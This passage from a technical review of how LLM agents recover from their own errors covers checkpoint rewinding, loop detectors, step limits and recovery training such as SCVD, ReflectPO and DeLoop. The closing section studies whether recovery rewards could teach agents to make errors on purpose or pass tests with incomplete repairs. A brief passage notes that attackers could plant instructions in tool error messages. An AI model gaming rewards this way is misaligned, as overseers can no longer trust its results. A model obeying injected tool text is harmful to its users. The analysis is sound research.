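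Restarting with notes resembles Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), in which an agent writes a reflection on a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In the MettleBench version, the notes come from the program that checks the work. The approach doesn't always help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 solved 70.8% of tasks when it restarted with notes, 78.7% when it continued, and 83.1% with AgentRewind. The last two results differ by only about four tasks.

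Removing parts of AgentRewind shows how much they depend on each other:

| Version | Success on MettleBench (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

When the harness restored the conversation but not the files, agents did much worse than if they had simply continued (62.2%), because the conversation no longer matched the files. This fits the earlier AppWorld experiment, in which false reports about a database also hurt performance.

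Agents also did worse when they went back without a note than when they continued. One likely reason is that the model ran at temperature zero, so without a note it would tend to repeat its mistake, much as the small model did after a clean retry.

The largest uncertainty is whether agents would know when to rewind in ordinary work. On MettleBench, an outside program flagged unmet requirements for them, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on such checks. Coding agents often submit wrong work after their own tests have passed, and they would then have no reason to rewind.

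### Loop detectors and step limits

Simpler safeguards stop or interrupt an agent without restoring anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fixed limit on steps, a detector that breaks a loop after a set number of identical calls, and a check for whether the agent's state has changed recently. A detector that counts only identical calls can interrupt sensible retries and miss repeated calls that are worded differently.

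*AgentTether* (2026) detects repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments and adds a correction to the tool's next result. The correction may work better in a new user message, since Woo and colleagues found that most models followed guidance better there. Blocking repeated calls can fail, as in the earlier experiment where Qwen3-8B kept attempting them.

The right step limit depends heavily on the model. Jain and Vedam used recorded runs to estimate the effect of making an agent allowed 30 calls restart after 16. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate on seven tasks rose from 82.9% to 85.1%, with the whole gain coming from one failed run, and there was no benefit on 12 further tasks. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate fell from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successful runs needed more than 16 calls.

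Allowing more calls does not always help either. When Jain and Vedam gave Luna 60 calls on four tasks that it had failed to solve within 30, only one of 20 attempts succeeded, at call 17, which was within the original limit. Most of the other attempts ended after a series of invalid tool calls.

A monitor that predicts failure should do better than a fixed limit, but its accuracy doesn't determine whether restarting will help. Suppose that the current run has a chance q of succeeding, and that a fresh attempt with the remaining budget has a chance p. The monitor stops a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. Jain and Vedam show that the change in the success rate is then:

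change = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart turns into failures. If q is 0.5, τ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time. Using it still lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never work, but raises it by 35 points if they work 80% of the time. This may explain why restarting from scratch helped so little in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, since many of the stopped runs were probably on tasks that the model would fail again.

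Such monitors can save money even when they don't improve results. Wang, Lyu and colleagues set theirs so that it stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and it saved 15% to 20% of the tokens across four models.

### When should someone step in?

A supervisor that reacts to every error will often interrupt an agent that is about to fix the problem. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents recovered from about half of their errors without help, so the researchers recommend intervening mainly when recovery seems unlikely. Waiting is riskier when the next action could do lasting damage.

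*Sentry* (2026) has an outside model read an agent's recent steps and decide whether to intervene. The model checks for invalid actions, lack of progress, and reasoning that the evidence does not support. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), even human annotators did not agree on whether an agent should pause, reflect or ask for clarification, though they roughly agreed on which part of the run had gone wrong. The sample was very small.

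Outside help can also make a capable agent worse. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested a system that sends corrective prompts during a run, which helped a weak agent but lowered the success rate of a strong one. On MettleBench, Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model review every action and block any it flagged as unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed. By contrast, telling agents in BOBA-Bench that a hidden test had failed raised the share of completed chains. That message was always correct and left the agent to decide what to do, which may be why it helped.

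### Actions that cannot be undone

Guidance that encourages retries increases the risk of duplicate payments described earlier. Woo and colleagues tested their guidance only on read-only tools and benchmark tools, and did not measure side effects. They recommend limiting it to read-only calls, calls that are safe to repeat, and systems that discard duplicates, but their software doesn't yet enforce this.

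Moving error messages into the user's turn also creates a security risk. Models tend to give users more authority than tools, so an attacker who controls a tool could hide instructions in an error message.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. It avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint by taking their results from its log. But if an agent makes a payment and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the payment disappears from its conversation even though the money has been sent. Unless the agent mentions the payment in its note, it may pay again. A harness could reduce this risk by keeping a separate list of actions taken outside the folder and showing it to the agent after every reset.

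## Can training teach agents to respond better to their own errors?

Developers often train an agent to imitate successful runs by a person or a stronger model. These demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the agent gets little practice at repairing them. The agent also makes mistakes that the demonstrator would not have made. For example, if the agent has a 2% chance at each step of departing from anything its demonstrations showed, about 64% of its runs will include at least one departure by step 50 (1 − 0.98^50). After the first departure, the agent is in a situation that its training hardly covered.

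In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well differently trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B could recover from failing runs. They collected runs in which the model had scored zero, cut them off at a random step and had each version continue from there. The tasks came from the simulated shop WebShop and from two text-based worlds, one for science experiments and one for crafting items. A version trained only on its own perfect runs averaged 10.8 out of 100, and one trained on GPT-4o's perfect runs averaged 8.3.

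An agent can be good at a task and still be poor at recovery. ETO is an older method that trains a model on demonstrations and then on comparisons between good and bad runs:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Score from a fresh start | Score when continuing failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

The ETO agent solved 75% of the crafting tasks from a fresh start but none when it continued from a failed run. The failed runs came from tasks that were hard for the untrained model, so any agent would probably have had a lower success rate on them. Task difficulty cannot explain the large gap between the two agents in the last column, because both continued failed runs from the same source.

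Small models that Wu and colleagues trained on demonstrations with planted mistakes recognised far fewer natural errors than planted ones, so planting mistakes is not an easy solution.

### Two early methods

SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers on a second attempt. On maths problems, the trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model. The share of correct answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, so the model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone. Training on fixed pairs of wrong and right answers worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing programs that the researchers supplied, but it made the model worse at correcting its own programs.

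Agent-R extends the idea to tasks with many steps. It samples many runs of each task and pairs a bad run with a good one that began the same way. The model marks the first action in the bad run that it identifies as wrong. The software cuts the run there, adds a sentence saying that a mistake was made, and attaches the rest of the good run. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on these combined runs along with ordinary good ones, then repeated the process twice with the improved model. Marking the error early raised the recovery score to 46.8, compared with 35.7 when they attached the good run only after the whole bad run.

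After training, the model also marked its first error much earlier in a bad run. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as better error detection, but a model that had only become more likely to label any step an error would also do this.

Another weakness of the combined runs is that the good part started from the state before the bad actions, so it doesn't show how to undo their effects. This matters little in a shopping task where the agent can search again, but an agent that has overwritten a file needs to learn how to get it back. Newer methods avoid the problem by continuing from the state the error left behind.

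### Learning from a teacher that takes over

Luo and colleagues had found that agents check nearly every solution but miss or fail to repair many errors. They designed a training method to address this, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD). Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The students were three Qwen3.5 models and the teacher was GLM-5.2. The method has four steps:

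1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defects and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the result passes the official tests, and they delete the temporary instruction from the record.
4. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's actions, given everything that came before them.

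The training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log(probability of the teacher's action, given the task and the history so far)

The sum covers only the steps after the teacher takes over. The student's earlier mistakes remain in the history, so the student learns to respond to them without learning to make them. When the student's solution was already correct, the example shows how to check it and stop.

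Luo and colleagues compared SCVD with ordinary distillation, in which the teacher does the whole task and the student imitates all of it. Both methods used the same tasks and the same number of examples, about 7,500 for each student. The table shows average success over three runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which resembles the training tasks, and on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which do not:

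| Student and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

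On Terminal-Bench, models trained with SCVD scored 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than the original models and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than models trained with ordinary distillation. SCVD had a small and mixed effect on bug fixing, while ordinary distillation made all three student models worse at it. SCVD therefore taught skills for terminal tasks without doing much damage to other abilities, but there is little sign that better checking carried over to bug fixing.

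Part of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from better first solutions. On average, the share of first complete solutions that were correct rose by 5.5 points, although the training covered only what happens after the first complete solution. The improvement between the first solution and the last also rose, from 19.7 to 27.0 points, which is equivalent to fixing about 35% of wrong first solutions, up from 24%. This measure combines finding errors with repairing them, so it doesn't show which improved more.

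To test whether the mistakes had to be the student's own, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples. A different model wrote the first solutions in each set, and the teacher, GLM-5.2, checked and repaired them all. The student scored 33.3% when the first solutions were its own, about 31.5% when they came from related models and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. This is the order we would expect if a student learns best from its own mistakes, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only about four of 89 tasks, and scores varied by several points from run to run.

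### Practising recovery with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own runs, making actions that lead to good results more likely. This may be one reason thinking models resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum task. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning also teaches agents to recover from their errors.

The small model Qwen3-8B was first tested without further training on customer service conversations from τ²-bench and on requests from BFCL-v3 that require several rounds of tool calls. GPT-5.6 Terra judged which steps were wrong and whether a later step corrected them. The model made at least one error in 83.7% of runs and corrected 18.74% of its wrong steps. Among the customer service runs with errors, it corrected every error in only 3.4%.

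ReflectPO adds practice at recovery to reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts each task eight times.
2. The software looks for places where the model could have done better. One kind is a point where attempts with the same beginning split and then got very different results. Another is a point where an attempt returns to the same actions and results as earlier in the run.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint about what to reconsider.
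4. The software restores the environment to its state at that point, adds the hint, and lets the model finish the task.
5. The software removes the hint before it updates the model, so the model learns to take the new actions without help.

All the actions that the model takes after the restart receive the same credit:

credit = (score of the new run − score of the original run) / s

Here s measures how much credits vary in the current batch, and the result is limited to between −1 and 1. Training makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, so if a hint misleads the model and lowers its score, the model learns not to respond that way.

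Actions in the original attempts receive credit by a different rule. It takes the average score of the attempts that chose an action at a given point and subtracts the average score of all attempts that reached that point. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, including three of the four that looked up the customer's account first. Looking up the account then gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, before division by s.

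This second rule has nothing to do with recovery, but it produced almost half of the gain over Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| Reinforce++ | 41.3 |
| Reinforce++ with the new credit rule | 43.2 |
| ReflectPO | 45.4 |

Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but barely changed the recovery rate. ReflectPO reduced errors further and raised the recovery rate by 2.49 percentage points over Reinforce++. If Reinforce++ left the rate near its original 18.7%, the ReflectPO model recovered from only about 21% of its erroneous steps. Most of the improvement in task scores therefore probably comes from making fewer errors. The 2.49-point gain could understate how much the model's ability to recover improved, if training mainly removed the errors that were easiest to fix.

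One of the successful recoveries shows what the training aims for. A user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. In a single step, the agent converted the amount to 2,857.14 US dollars but set the limit to 20,000. In its next reasoning, it noticed that it had used the wrong currency and corrected the limit. The tool had returned no error when it accepted the wrong value, so the agent found the mistake by comparing two results already in its context.

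### Training on repeated calls

An agent's own loops can supply training examples without a teacher, hints or any measure of success. DeLoop, by Chen and colleagues, runs an agent on practice tasks and looks for calls that repeat an earlier call and get the same result. It pairs each repeated call with the first later action that is a different call and not itself a repeat. In the server-counting example, it pairs the repeated search with the action that marked the server as visited. DeLoop trains Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these pairs, 82.6% of which came from failed runs.

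The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes one action more likely relative to another in the same context. For each action, let g be the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. Then:

loss = −log σ(β × [g(later action) − g(repeated call)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the probability of the later action rises relative to that of the repeated call, even if both probabilities fall.

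With summarised histories, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to 4.7. Its success rate hardly changed (25.1% to 25.9%), possibly because it could not solve most of the tasks even without loops. Success rose more for the larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, so Chen and colleagues also compared runs over the same range of steps. In steps six to ten, loops made up 22.3% of Qwen3-8B's actions before training and 4.1% after, so the reduction is not just a result of stopping sooner.

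To see what replaced the repeated calls, they took 250 histories that had originally led to a loop and let the model choose one action:

| Next action | Original Qwen3-8B | After DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| Takes the action that originally ended the loop | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Ends the task with an answer | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Anything else, including unreadable output | 60.0% | 50.8% |

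The model became much less likely to repeat itself, but no more likely to take the action that had originally ended the loop. It often submitted an answer instead. DeLoop seems to teach an agent to stop repeating itself more than to correct its errors.

The good action in each pair still matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random action from the same history, 41.9% of runs still had loops. Training the model only to imitate the good actions also worked poorly, leaving loops in 37.7% of runs.

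Stopping early did not seem to reduce accuracy. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, the same share as the original model, which took 13 steps. But answering sooner is a doubtful improvement when an agent has not found the problem, since users may prefer to hear that it is stuck.

DeLoop also made the model less likely to repeat a call when it had good reason to. At test points where the result of a call had changed since the agent first made it, the model repeated the call 36.1% of the time after training, down from 51.7%. At points where the original model had looped, repeats fell by half, from 16.5% to 8.3%, so the model learned only partly to distinguish the two cases.

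Temporary faults could make this worse. If a service returns the same error twice and works on the third call, DeLoop's rule classifies the second call as a loop, even though it was a reasonable retry. Developers who use the method with unreliable tools would need to exclude such cases from the training pairs.

The reduction in loops carried over to other tasks better than the gains in success did. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B on additional pairs from household and terminal tasks. In AppWorld, which supplied no training pairs, the share of runs with a loop fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% and success from 3.5% to 1.5%. Success was already too low before training for these changes to show much. Training Qwen3-32B only on CodeGym, however, raised its success on the household tasks in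 ALFWorld from 33.6% to 42.5%.

### Agents that operate graphical interfaces

Agents that work with a mouse and screenshots often have to recover from errors that become visible only several steps later. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated training data for such agents by growing a tree of runs for each task. The software starts new attempts from points in successful runs where the model often proposes a wrong action, to discover new kinds of error. In failed runs, a model locates the error and writes advice based on neighbouring attempts, and an agent then tries to recover from the point of the error.

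This method, called RoTS, produced 800,000 training examples, each a single step. Other models filter out the wrong steps, so even a failed run can contribute its good ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on the data and tested it on 1,216 cases that began up to five steps after a real agent's error. The table shows how often models completed the task:

| Model | Right after the error | 1 step later | 3 steps later | 5 steps later |
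|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| RoTS-7B | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% |

The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates what RoTS taught about recovery, because the untrained model could barely complete such tasks. OpenCUA-7B, another computer-use model of the same size, is a better comparison. RoTS-7B led it by 2.8 points right after the error and by 7.7 points five steps later. This suggests that the data helped most with older errors, though the two models differ in other ways. Bu and colleagues found that RoTS-7B's success rate still fell by more than a third when the error was five steps old.

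Hu and colleagues trained on much longer delays after an error. They started with real failures on desktop tasks and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from different points after the error. They first gave the model a hint that named only the wrong step. If that was not enough, later hints added the evidence that the step was wrong and the data it had affected. When the model could not recover even with hints, they used a stronger model instead. They kept a continuation only if it completed the task, and removed the hints before training. This produced about 8,600 runs with an average of 60 steps.

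After training, the model detected 35.2% of errors in new tasks, up from 19.9%, and its average score for partly completed work rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. This is the most direct evidence that training can improve detection. However, every test case contained an error, so a model that always reported one would also do well at detection. The higher score for partly completed work makes it less likely that such over-reporting explains the whole improvement.

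The model also improved at tasks with no inherited error. Given three tries, it completed 24.5% of MyPCBench tasks, up from 9.2% before training. On another benchmark, Odysseys, its score rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. Hu and colleagues built their training tasks by combining tasks from MyPCBench, so the gain there may partly reflect practice on similar material. The Odysseys gain suggests a broader benefit, but part of it could come from learning to complete long tasks in general.

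### Could agents learn to make errors on purpose?

Rewarding recovery carelessly could encourage an agent to make mistakes. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and each repaired error earns another 0.2. An agent that makes an error and fixes it would score 1.2, while one that works correctly from the start would score 1. ReflectPO avoids this by basing credit on the final score, so an agent gains nothing by making an error and then repairing it. In SCVD, the student never imitates the part of the run that contains its mistakes.

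The results show no sign of deliberate errors. ReflectPO made errors less common, and SCVD made first solutions more accurate. SCVD also doesn't seem to have caused many harmful false alarms, since the trained agents turned a correct first solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs.

Needless checking is harder to rule out. On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, SCVD agents made 1.5% to 17.1% fewer tool calls than the original models but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Ordinary distillation increased text by a similar factor, so the extra text probably comes from the students picking up the teacher's wordy style. Total token use still fell, slightly or substantially depending on the model, because the agents took fewer turns and reread their history less often.

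A more likely problem is that agents learn to make incomplete repairs. SCVD keeps any run that passes the final tests, and ReflectPO rewards a higher final score. But an agent can complete a task without undoing the damage from its error, as with the duplicate payments in AppWorld. If the tests don't check for that damage, training will treat the run as a good recovery.
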